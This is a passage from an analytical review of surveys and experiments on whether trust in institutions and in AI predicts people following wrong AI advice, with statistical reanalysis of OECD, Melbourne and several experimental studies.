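These shares mean that the average person was confident about 2.2 of the six outcomes. But people varied widely: 35% were confident about none, 25% about one or two, 19% about three or four, and 22% about five or six. The OECD calls the first group "very skeptical", which is a little unfair because it also includes anyone who answered 5 or "don't know" to every question. On each question, up to a quarter of people gave one of those answers.

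Another OECD survey, from 2024, asked about a situation closer to that of Maria and Jonas. 40% of people thought it would be good for users if AI helped process applications to social programmes, while 25% thought it would not. Fewer than half (44%) were confident that their government would use AI to assess benefit applications only when doing so was safe and trustworthy.

The OECD found that people with high or moderately high trust in government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI. This pattern did not hold between countries. More than 40% of people expected none of the six outcomes in a mix of high-trust and low-trust countries: Norway, Iceland, Ireland, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Latvia and Slovakia. Koreans and the Swiss were notably more positive.

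Norway's place on that list is surprising, because Gillespie and colleagues had found most Norwegians confident in their government's use of AI. Differences between the surveys' scales probably explain much of the discrepancy. Gillespie and colleagues counted "moderate confidence", the middle answer of five, as confidence, while the OECD did not count the middle of its scale, so a Norwegian with lukewarm views would count as confident in the first survey and very sceptical in the second.

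The two surveys also allow a narrower test of the country pattern, because the OECD asked people how likely their government was to regulate new technologies, such as AI, appropriately. In Switzerland, Finland, Mexico, Australia and Korea, more than half thought it likely, and trust in AI averages 3.8 on the Melbourne scale. In Estonia, Slovenia, Ireland, Slovakia and Latvia, at most a third thought it likely, and trust in AI averages 3.9. These are only ten countries from the two extremes, but they show no sign that trust in AI is higher where more people expect their government to regulate new technologies appropriately.

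### How a link can hold within countries and vanish between them

People who trust institutions more can be more optimistic about AI even when countries with higher trust are not. An invented example shows how this happens. Three countries have three residents each, and every resident rates their trust in institutions and their trust in AI from 0 to 10.

| Country | First resident: institutions / AI | Second resident: institutions / AI | Third resident: institutions / AI | Country average: institutions / AI |
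|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 5 / 4 | 7 / 5 | 9 / 6 | 7 / 5 |
| Midland | 3 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 7 / 6 | 5 / 5 |
| Southland | 1 / 4 | 3 / 5 | 5 / 6 | 3 / 5 |

In all three countries, each extra point of trust in institutions goes with an extra half point of trust in AI. But average trust in AI is the same in every country, so someone who saw only the averages in the last column would conclude that institutional trust made no difference.

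Each country has its own starting level. If $x$ is a person's institutional trust and $y$ their trust in AI, then

$$y = a + 0.5x$$

where $a$ is 1.5 in Northland, 2.5 in Midland and 3.5 in Southland. All three countries have a resident with an institutional trust of exactly 5, and those three people rate their trust in AI at 4, 5 and 6. Something about Northland lowers everyone's trust in AI, and it happens to cancel out the country's advantage in institutional trust. In real countries it could be critical press coverage, older populations, good public services that leave AI less to improve, or just a national habit of avoiding high numbers in questionnaires. If Northland's starting level were a little lower still, the country would trust AI *less* than the others, and the comparison would look like Denmark and Romania.

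Inferring something about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy, and Lucau and colleagues warn readers about it. The reverse inference also fails. Someone who studied only Northlanders would find a strong link and might wrongly predict that Northlanders trust AI more than Southlanders.

The correlation within each country is 1. The country averages show no link, because average trust in AI is the same in all three countries, so the correlation between countries is technically undefined. Pooling all nine people gives an intermediate correlation of 0.71. A survey that mixes many countries and reports a single correlation may therefore not accurately describe the relationship either within countries or between them.

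Age groups within a country can show the same pattern as the three invented countries. In the OECD data, older people trust their national government slightly more than younger people do, yet the share who expect nothing good from government AI rises from 24% among people under 30 to 41% among people aged 50 and over. Older people view AI less favorably to begin with, perhaps because it is unfamiliar, and this outweighs the effect of their slightly higher trust in government. An agency that looked only at age groups might conclude that trust in government makes people suspicious of its AI.

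### Confidence in regulation and general trust

The OECD also used a regression to predict how many of the six outcomes a person was confident about. The regression gave each country its own starting level, as in the invented example, so the results compare people with others in the same country. It also held age, sex, education and knowledge of AI constant. The coefficients below show how many more of the six outcomes one group was confident about than an otherwise similar group.

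| Comparison | Extra outcomes |
|---|---|
| Expects government to regulate new technologies appropriately | 0.75 |
| Could explain AI to others, against not knowing what it is | 0.74 |
| Expects government to balance the interests of generations | 0.40 |
| Expects the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions | 0.39 |
| Expects government to cooperate with stakeholders | 0.38 |
| Aged 18 to 29, against 50 and over | 0.35 |
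| Expects agencies to use personal data only for legitimate purposes | 0.25 |
| Man, against woman | 0.21 |

The average person was confident about 2.2 outcomes, so a difference of 0.75 is large. Trust in the national government and, less strongly, trust in the civil service were also associated with optimism, but both associations were weaker than the one between optimism and confidence in regulation.

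General trust may matter more than its own coefficient indicates. That coefficient measures what trust in government adds among people who already agree about regulation, personal data and everything else on the list. But Maria may expect the government to regulate AI well because she trusts the government, and the regression would then attribute her optimism to her view of regulation. If trusting the government made people 40 percentage points more likely to expect good regulation, trust would add $0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.3$ outcomes through that route alone, on top of its own coefficient.

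The line about greenhouse gases suggests a different problem. Believing that one's country will cut emissions has no obvious bearing on AI, yet it predicts optimism about government AI better than believing that agencies handle personal data properly. The OECD favours the explanation that people have a general view of whether their government can manage difficult long-term problems and apply it to both. Another explanation is that some people give higher numbers throughout a questionnaire. Either way, the OECD's six questions seem to measure opinion of the government at least as much as opinion of AI. The OECD itself suggests that for many people "AI" is a broad shorthand, shaped partly by general trust in government. A link between trusting the government and expecting it to use AI well is believable but unsurprising.

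Gillespie and colleagues asked about AI more broadly and got a similar ranking. They pooled data from all 47 countries to model what predicts trust in AI. The strongest predictor was what they call the institutional pathway, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for AI literacy and −0.08 for perceived risks. The model accounted for 79% of the variation in trust.

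The label "institutional" is misleading, and "confidence in AI governance" would be a better name for this pathway. It combines the belief that current rules and safeguards make AI safe with confidence that organisations will develop and use AI in the public interest. Those organisations include universities, hospitals, banks, retailers and big technology companies as well as the government. Respondents were not asked whether they trust parliament or the courts. Someone who distrusts the state but thinks well of Google could score quite high.

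Some of the questions also come very close to asking about trust in AI itself. One asks whether there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI. A person who is comfortable with AI will tend to agree whatever the safeguards are. And 83% of people said they knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, so most of those who rated the rules as adequate or inadequate cannot have had a particular rule in mind. The model also pools countries, which creates the problem that Northland and Southland illustrate. Gillespie and colleagues warn against interpreting the model causally, and 0.62 is probably too high an estimate of how much confidence in governance increases trust in AI.

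In the OECD survey, 56% of Finns thought their government would probably regulate new technologies appropriately. In the Melbourne survey, about a year earlier, only 23% agreed that current AI rules and safeguards were adequate. The same person could hold both views, trusting the government to regulate AI but thinking it has not yet done so. That person would have high institutional trust and still have a good reason to be careful with AI.

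### Domestic chatbots, foreign chatbots and elected representatives

The OECD and Melbourne surveys covered AI in general or government AI, while Huang and colleagues asked Chinese users about two products, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. Participants with high institutional trust favoured DeepSeek more clearly in emotional trust, such as willingness to share their feelings and ideas with the chatbot, than in ratings of competence and reliability. DeepSeek scored 3.20 out of 5 among participants with low institutional trust and 3.68 among those with high institutional trust, a difference of 0.48. For ChatGPT, the scores were 3.11 and 3.25, a difference of 0.14.

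This is the best survey evidence for trust transfer in the narrow sense. The same people rated both products, so a general tendency to give high marks cannot explain why one gained more than three times as much as the other. But the evidence concerns feelings more than advice. One question on emotional trust asks whether people would be upset if DeepSeek suspended its service, which seems to measure habit more than trust. The trust questionnaire also mixes AI policy with general politics, such as whether the Party and the government enjoy high prestige among ordinary citizens. Many participants were students, with an average age of 19, and using ChatGPT in mainland China usually takes some effort to get around restrictions, so people who use it may not be typical of others.

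Distrust of politicians could also make chatbots attractive, as the substitution account suggests. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* seems at first to support this. The project runs Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys with about 1,000 participants per round. In rounds between March and August 2025, participants consistently said that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. More of them trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interests than trusted faith or community leaders. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher.

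But this compares two averages, and substitution is a claim about individuals. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 50 trust their chatbot and 30 trust their representatives. All 30 may be among the 50, which would look like trust transfer. Or there may be no overlap, so that nobody who trusts their chatbot trusts their representatives, as substitution predicts. The averages are the same in both cases, so we would need to know how each person answered both questions to tell them apart.

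The Collective Intelligence Project reported that people trusted their chatbots but not the companies that make them. This gap would be unlikely if trust in an organisation passed automatically to its products. Apparently many people judge a chatbot by their own experience with it and pay little attention to who built it. It is less clear whether they would do the same with a benefit office's chatbot, which most people use rarely.

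### Stated trust and checking

All these results concern attitudes, which do not always predict how much people use AI. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while their average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3. Lucau and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Denmark, where private use of generative AI rose from 33% to 62% in just over two years although trust stayed low.

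Trusting individuals use AI more often, with a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between institutional trust and the rated competence of AI. Multiplying the two would give an expected correlation of about 0.13 between institutional trust and use. However, the two figures come from very different samples, and people who use AI often may still check everything it produces.

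One question in the Melbourne survey comes closer to measuring reliance. Gillespie and colleagues asked employees who use AI how often they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it. Of these employees, 66% had done so at least rarely, and 42% had done so sometimes or more often. Among students, 76% had done so at least rarely.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG also published results for single countries. Their *Trust attitudes and use of AI Austria snapshot* (2025) reports 62%, and their *Trust attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot* (2025) reports 51%. Melbourne Business School reports 57% for Australia.

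| Country | Relied on AI output without evaluating it | Trust in AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 62% | 3.9 |
| Australia | 57% | 3.6 |
| New Zealand | 51% | 3.6 |

The order is what we would expect if trust in AI made people check less, but four countries provide only weak evidence, and differences in how often people use AI could also explain it. The question asks whether people have *ever* skipped the check, and people who use AI more have had more chances to. Someone who skips the check 5% of the time has about a 51% chance of having done so at least once in 14 uses, and about a 62% chance in 19 uses. Those percentages match the results for New Zealand and Austria, so employees in the two countries could have identical checking habits and still give these answers if the Austrians had used AI a few more times.

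People may also be reluctant to admit that they did not check AI output, and that reluctance may vary between countries. The question does not distinguish correct output from incorrect output, so it cannot measure overreliance. In the same survey, 56% of employees who use AI said they had made mistakes in their work because of it, which suggests that much of what they failed to check was wrong.

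## Experiments on who follows wrong AI advice

In several recent experiments, researchers gave people some wrong AI advice and also measured a characteristic such as trust in AI, intelligence or enjoyment of thinking. In the two that compared people by their view of AI, those with a more favorable view followed more wrong advice. Neither included questions about government, parliament or the courts, so any link with institutional trust has to be inferred.

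### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces one's own reasoning. They tested people on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

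Some participants had a ChatGPT window next to each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. The first experiment, in a university laboratory, included 238 people with ChatGPT and 121 without it.

Participants without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including the nearly half of puzzles on which they never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. These rates correspond to a signal detection sensitivity of about 0.6 and a threshold of about −1.1, far more lenient than the hypothetical high-trust user's −0.5.

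The 79.8% follow rate overstates how much harm the advice did, because the assistant gave wrong answers that people tend to give anyway. Participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles with wrong advice, so they followed it on about 42% of all such puzzles. But their accuracy was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people without the assistant. This suggests that wrong advice replaced a right answer in roughly a third of the cases where people followed it, and that they would have been wrong anyway in the rest. The share would be higher if opening the chat also prompted some people to find the right answer. Shaw and Nave did not collect answers before participants saw the advice, so nobody can check this estimate for individual participants.

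Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. A related experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), found that AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate.

After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI. Shaw and Nave found that participants one standard deviation more trusting had 3.47 times the odds of following wrong advice. If a typical participant follows wrong advice 80% of the time, someone one standard deviation more trusting would follow it about 93% of the time, and someone one standard deviation less trusting about 54%. More trusting participants also opened the chat more often, with an odds ratio of 1.64 per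 standard deviation.

The experiment asked about trust last, so participants who had caught the assistant making a mistake may have reported less trust in AI because of it. The estimate of 3.47 is therefore probably too high.

Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments, with 485 and 450 people, and found the same general pattern. In the last one, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. This weakened the effect of wrong advice but did not remove it. In the combined data from 1,372 people, those who trusted AI more had a wider gap between their accuracy with right advice and their accuracy with wrong advice. Accepting advice more readily would widen the gap.

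Participants had good reason to expect right answers, so these results don't prove that they were careless. Chatbots now almost always solve puzzles of this kind, and nobody had told participants that this one would be wrong half the time.

### Attitudes measured a week earlier

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) avoided the timing problem for at least some of its participants. The researchers first asked 3,187 US residents on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. A week later, they invited the same people to a seemingly unrelated job, and 1,230 completed it. They then recruited others who had not taken the survey, bringing the total to 2,784.

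Participants checked ten figures on greenhouse gas emissions. For each one, they saw a table from a company report and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared all the figures themselves. The first three were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group, and the researchers did not score them. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Everyone earned £1.95, and half of the participants could win another £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The chance of a bonus made no meaningful difference.

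People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall. This held after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental conditions. They call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance, but the only other personal characteristics they compared were demographic, and they did not measure intelligence or enjoyment of thinking. They show the effect size only in charts, so it is hard to compare with Shaw and Nave's odds ratios.

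The sceptics did better partly because so much of the advice was wrong. They also rejected more of the *correct* figures, as people with a stricter threshold would. In the earlier signal detection example, the high-trust user did better than the low-trust user when the AI was right 80% of the time. If the AI were right on only three questions out of seven, as in this experiment, the high-trust user would do worse, making errors on about 35% of questions compared with 31% for the low-trust user. Beck and colleagues' finding that people with favourable attitudes overrely more should therefore apply fairly widely, but their finding that sceptics are more accurate may not apply to an AI that is usually right.

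Scepticism is also of limited help when people cannot recognise an error. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a figure from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of those they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. The chatbot's mistake about Maria's earnings is of the last kind. Someone who has never read the rules on benefits could be very suspicious of the chatbot and still not know which of its answers to reject.

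The first three figures had almost no effect on how people treated the other seven. Participants who started with three wrong figures were no better at catching later errors, perhaps because nobody told them those figures were wrong. In this task, people's views of AI a week earlier mattered more than their first experience of the system. This slightly supports the idea that institutional trust could matter, since people bring that with them too. But the six questions were about AI and automation, and people who like automation may still distrust the state.

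### Paid choices and persuasive conversations

An earlier experiment, reported in *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), helped establish that people overrely on AI even when it costs them money. Participants received advice and then made decisions with real payoffs. They followed AI advice that contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment, and their choices often harmed other people as well as themselves. The experiment examined trust in AI, not trust in institutions.

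Researchers have since found that the "AI" label is only part of the explanation. Irlenbusch describes a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues in which people followed advice that encouraged dishonesty to a similar extent whether or not they knew it came from an AI. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2026), people relied more on an algorithm's advice when their pay depended on their performance. Other experiments in Irlenbusch's survey found underreliance. For example, people kept control of a decision even after seeing that the AI performed better.

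Most of these experiments used short, fixed advice, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) let participants talk with the adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The chatbot argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. The first of the four experiments had 123 participants, all psychology undergraduates.

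When nobody told participants which answers were right, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, while one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. With feedback, reliance on the wrong chatbot fell to 21%. Participants' reliance was high from the beginning and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

In the last experiment, chatbots persuaded people more often than human advisers did (83% compared with 65%). That may reflect trust in AI, or chatbots may argue better than other study participants. Jones and colleagues asked people to rate their adviser only at the end, so these ratings have the same weakness as Shaw and Nave's trust scores.

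### Dutch citizens, civil servants and police officers

In the experiments closest to public administration, conducted in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked citizens to judge teachers. Participants received a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, so the experiment found no sign that people defer to machines in particular. A second experiment gave the same result.

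The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits what they already believe about a group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

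A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to algorithms, but this time no selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm that discriminated against some families. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the second in both participants and timing, so we cannot tell which explains the change.

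Dutch police officers also seem to accept advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts where crime will occur. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations made no difference. The experiment measured trust in the recommendations, not in the police or the government. Officers who behave this way will reject some bad advice, but they will also reject correct advice when their own judgement is wrong.

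The Netherlands usually counts as a high-trust country, yet Dutch participants showed no special deference to algorithms. The experiments therefore count against the strong claim that living under generally trusted institutions is enough to make people defer to algorithms in public decisions. Whether the country counts as high-trust does depend on the institution and the date, though, since Dutch trust in the government jumped after the October 2025 election.

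The result is weaker evidence about overreliance, because it concerns the difference between how often people follow an algorithm and how often they follow an expert. Suppose that 60% of people in a high-trust country follow a misleading prediction, whether it comes from an algorithm or an expert, and that 40% do so in a low-trust country. An experimenter in either country would find no difference between the two sources and report no automation bias, even though people in the high-trust country follow misleading advice more often. Trust in institutions could easily increase reliance on both sources, since people may trust an office's experts and its software for the same reason.

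An experiment in a single country cannot rule out an effect of national trust on whether people follow wrong AI advice. All the participants live with the same courts, press and recent scandals, so the experimenter cannot see what would happen if national trust were lower. Researchers could compare Dutch people who trust their government with Dutch people who do not, but these experiments mainly compared types of advice and types of teacher.

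### Trust compared with intelligence, confidence and AI knowledge

Shaw and Nave's data allow the most direct comparison between trust in AI and other personal characteristics. Shaw and Nave measured need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) with five questions and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) with a two-minute test. The table shows odds ratios for a difference of one standard deviation in each characteristic. The last column covers puzzles on which people consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer. It compares following that answer with rejecting it and finding the right one.

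| Characteristic | Solving the puzzle despite wrong advice (first experiment) | Following wrong advice after opening the chat (first experiment) | Following wrong advice, against correcting it (all experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 0.36 | 3.47 | 4.36 |
| Need for cognition | 1.86 | 0.74 (not significant) | 0.46 |
| Fluid intelligence | 1.96 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

We can compare a ratio below 1 with one above 1 by dividing 1 by the smaller ratio. In the first experiment, fluid intelligence had a ratio of 0.23, which converts to about 4.3, so it was slightly more closely linked to following wrong advice than trust was. In the combined data, trust had the strongest link, at 4.36, compared with about 2.7 for intelligence and 2.2 for need for cognition. The timing of the trust questions probably makes the link with trust look stronger in this comparison, because catching the assistant's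 mistakes can lower people's trust within minutes but has little effect on their intelligence.

Trust and intelligence also seem to affect reliance on advice differently. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, trust in AI strongly predicted how often people followed the assistant's advice overall, while intelligence and need for cognition did not. We would expect this if trust makes people more willing to accept any advice and intelligence helps them tell right advice from wrong. More intelligent people would then follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, with little change in the total.

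Need for cognition predicts resistance to wrong advice less consistently. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on it used the chat less and did better when the assistant was wrong. But once they had opened the chat, they were not reliably better at rejecting wrong advice. Perhaps they did better mainly because they liked to solve the puzzle themselves. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, where people could not avoid the conversation, those with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best.

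Self-confidence can protect people from bad advice, but it can also make them reject good advice. According to *Knowing About Knowing*, people who overestimate their own competence tend to rely on AI too little. Irlenbusch reports that managers often refused to leave hiring decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own recruiting skill, but delegated more after receiving feedback on their errors. Confidence may help when it is justified. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that argued for the truth were more persuasive than those that argued for a falsehood only when participants had been very confident in their first answer.

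The evidence on AI knowledge is mixed. Shaw and Nave cite research by Tully and colleagues (2025) in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. In the Melbourne survey, people with more AI literacy trusted AI slightly more, but the literacy scores were mostly self-rated and may partly measure confidence. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment in nine countries suggests that the relationship may not be linear.

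### The missing question about institutions

None of the experiments described here reports a coefficient for institutional trust. The closest thing is probably a general propensity to trust, which Irlenbusch lists among the characteristics that affect reliance on AI. But a person can be disposed to trust others and still distrust the government.

For now, a link can only be estimated in two steps, as in the earlier calculation that assumed two correlations of 0.3. Shaw and Nave's odds ratio of 3.47 corresponds to a logistic coefficient of 1.25. A standard formula turns this into an approximate correlation between trust in AI and the underlying tendency to follow wrong advice:

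$$r \approx \frac{1.25}{\sqrt{1.25^2 + \pi^2/3}} \approx 0.57$$

Multiplying this by Huang and colleagues' correlation of 0.28 between institutional trust and the rated competence of AI gives an estimated correlation of about 0.16 between institutional trust and following wrong advice, compared with 0.09 in the earlier calculation. The new estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, the formula ignores other stable differences between participants, and Huang and colleagues' questions about institutions dealt partly with AI policy. The two multiplied figures also come from different countries and measure trust in AI differently.

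Beck and colleagues could have tested directly whether trust in institutions predicts overreliance by adding a few questions about trust in government and the courts to their first survey. Detecting a correlation of 0.16 with 80% power would take only about 300 people, and 1,230 completed both parts. They might still have missed a correlation of 0.09, because a score based on only four wrong figures per person is noisy.

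## Experiments run in more than one country

To find out whether national levels of trust affect how people treat AI advice, researchers have to give the same task to people in several countries. One experiment did this in nine countries and another in two, but neither asked participants how much they trusted their institutions.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants decided whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned immediately whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds per aircraft, and some or all of its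 features were hidden.

After their first answer, participants usually saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. On average, one round in nine had no advice. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. Horowitz and Kahn randomized all of this, including whether the advice was correct.

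Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and each question had two possible answers, so the advice would have contradicted their first answer only about half the time. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched in about 46% of disagreements. They had reason to doubt themselves, since they had identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing.

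Extensive testing raised the rate at which participants switched their answers after AI advice by only 1.7 percentage points. Skill at the task mattered more. Participants who got all five practice aircraft wrong switched over 25% of the time when an AI advised them, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied what people already knew about AI. They expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to overestimate it, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as was warranted. They combined a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience into an index from 0 to 1. The predicted rate of switching answers after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% at the top.

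The fall at the top is less certain than the rise. If $x$ is a person's score on the index and $p$ the probability of switching, the fitted curve is

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \text{constant} + 1.289x - 1.547x^2$$

which peaks at $x = 0.42$. About three quarters of participants scored below 0.31, so few people were on the falling part of the curve. The 16% also seems to be the prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the same coefficients give about 19%.

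### Good switches and bad switches

The overall rate of 23% includes switches to right answers as well as to wrong ones, so it does not measure overreliance. A low rate can also be unsafe if people reject correct advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

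In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn separate good switches from bad ones, for AI advice only. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches by those with the least background in AI were improvements, roughly what they would have achieved by switching at random. Among those with the most background, the share was nearly 70%. Knowing about AI may therefore help people tell right advice from wrong, and not just make them more or less willing to accept it. But the 70% figure is based on the few participants at the top of the AI background index.

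### An unresolved result for trust in AI

Horowitz and Kahn measured trust in AI by asking how far people agreed with seven statements, such as that AI is sinister or that it is on balance more accurate than humans. They write that people with more positive attitudes were more likely to follow the AI, but in their regression table the coefficient on "normalized AI sentiment" is negative in all four models of AI advice, and significantly different from zero at the 5% level in one. Taken at face value, this means that people who thought better of AI switched less.

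A higher sentiment score may mean a more negative view. The average trust score was 16 out of 28, above the midpoint, and participants agreed with the favourable statements more often than with the unfavourable ones, which suggests that a higher score means a more positive view. But the regression may use a reversed version of that score, and the appendix lists the statements but not how the researchers coded the answers.

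There are other possible explanations. The models control for background in AI, which is correlated with trust, and this could change the sign. In the raw averages, the least trusting people switched least and the relationship was curved, which a single coefficient would not show. The models also leave out about a third of the rounds with AI advice, presumably because some people answered "don't know" to questions about AI or politics. These points apply to the 2023 version of the paper, which Horowitz and Kahn published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. Until someone checks the coding, it is safer not to cite this experiment as evidence that trust in AI raises or lowers reliance.

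The sign of the coefficients is unreliable, but they all imply a small effect. One standard deviation of trust is about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with the largest of the four coefficients, −0.349, a difference of that size changes the odds of switching by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, an increase of one standard deviation in trust more than tripled the odds of following wrong advice. Part of the gap may arise because Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the task and because their assistant explained its answers. The smaller estimate comes from a much bigger sample, so the larger one may not be typical.

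### Why nine countries prove little about institutional trust

The experiment included no questions about parliament, the courts or the civil service. A question about trust in the armed forces would have been the most useful addition, because the task was military and participants might well have assumed that their own side supplied the adviser.

The regressions also gave each country its own baseline, as the OECD's did, to control for any tendency of Swedes, for example, to switch more than Russians. Horowitz and Kahn do not report the country coefficients, so readers cannot compare them with national trust scores.

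Their results do limit how large the differences between countries can be. Country and all the other variables in the model together explain about 1.5% of the variation in switching on AI advice. The standard deviation between countries can therefore be at most about

$$\sqrt{0.015 \times 0.23 \times 0.77} \approx 0.05$$

or five percentage points. That still leaves room for a gap of ten points between two countries, which would matter a great deal if most of it came from wrong advice.

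Even with the country coefficients, researchers would have only nine data points for correlating national trust with national switching. The correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. If it were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be strongly positive, absent or slightly negative. A single unusual country could create the correlation or remove it. Interviewing 10,000 people per country would make each country's average more precise but wouldn't increase the number of countries.

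The samples from China and Russia cover only urban adults, and some people there may hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust the government. Their reported trust might then be high for reasons unrelated to how they treat advice.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country sample. The cadets showed less automation bias and less algorithm aversion than the comparison group, and Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets' trust in the algorithm as better calibrated.

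Cadets have chosen a military career, so they presumably trust the armed forces more than most people do. If that trust were enough to make people defer to a military system, the cadets should have been *more* prone to overreliance. The result is weak evidence against that idea, because Kahn and colleagues did not measure institutional trust and cadets differ from the public in many other ways. For example, West Point teaches them about AI and making decisions under pressure. Kahn and colleagues think this training helps, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it.

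The cadets also took part nearly two years or more after the public did, by which time chatbots had become far more familiar. They came from an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. A comparison with American students surveyed in the same month would have been cleaner.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals who make hiring or lending decisions, about half in each of two countries. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had done well.

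About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from one of two AI systems that the researchers had trained on the applicants' results. One system used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The other left out both characteristics. The researchers told the professionals which kind of system they had, and warned those with the first system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

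The warning did not change how often participants followed the advice. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, which is a poor sign for laws that rely on human overseers to catch biased advice. But they did not follow either system very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they saw algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

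Ignoring the advice cost the professionals money. Bankers with the discriminatory system chose applicants who repaid 110 points on average, when following the system every time would have earned them 120. With the fair system they got 107 and could have had 115. (The systems may look better here than they would elsewhere, because they graded the same people whose results they had learned from.)

Yet the advice influenced their choices. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the discriminatory system slightly favoured men and chose fewer Italians. Whether this was overreliance depends on what counts as wrong advice. The discriminatory system was unfair, but it was the more accurate of the two, and following it paid better. The researchers did not ask for a choice before showing the grades, so they could not count how often the AI changed a person's mind.

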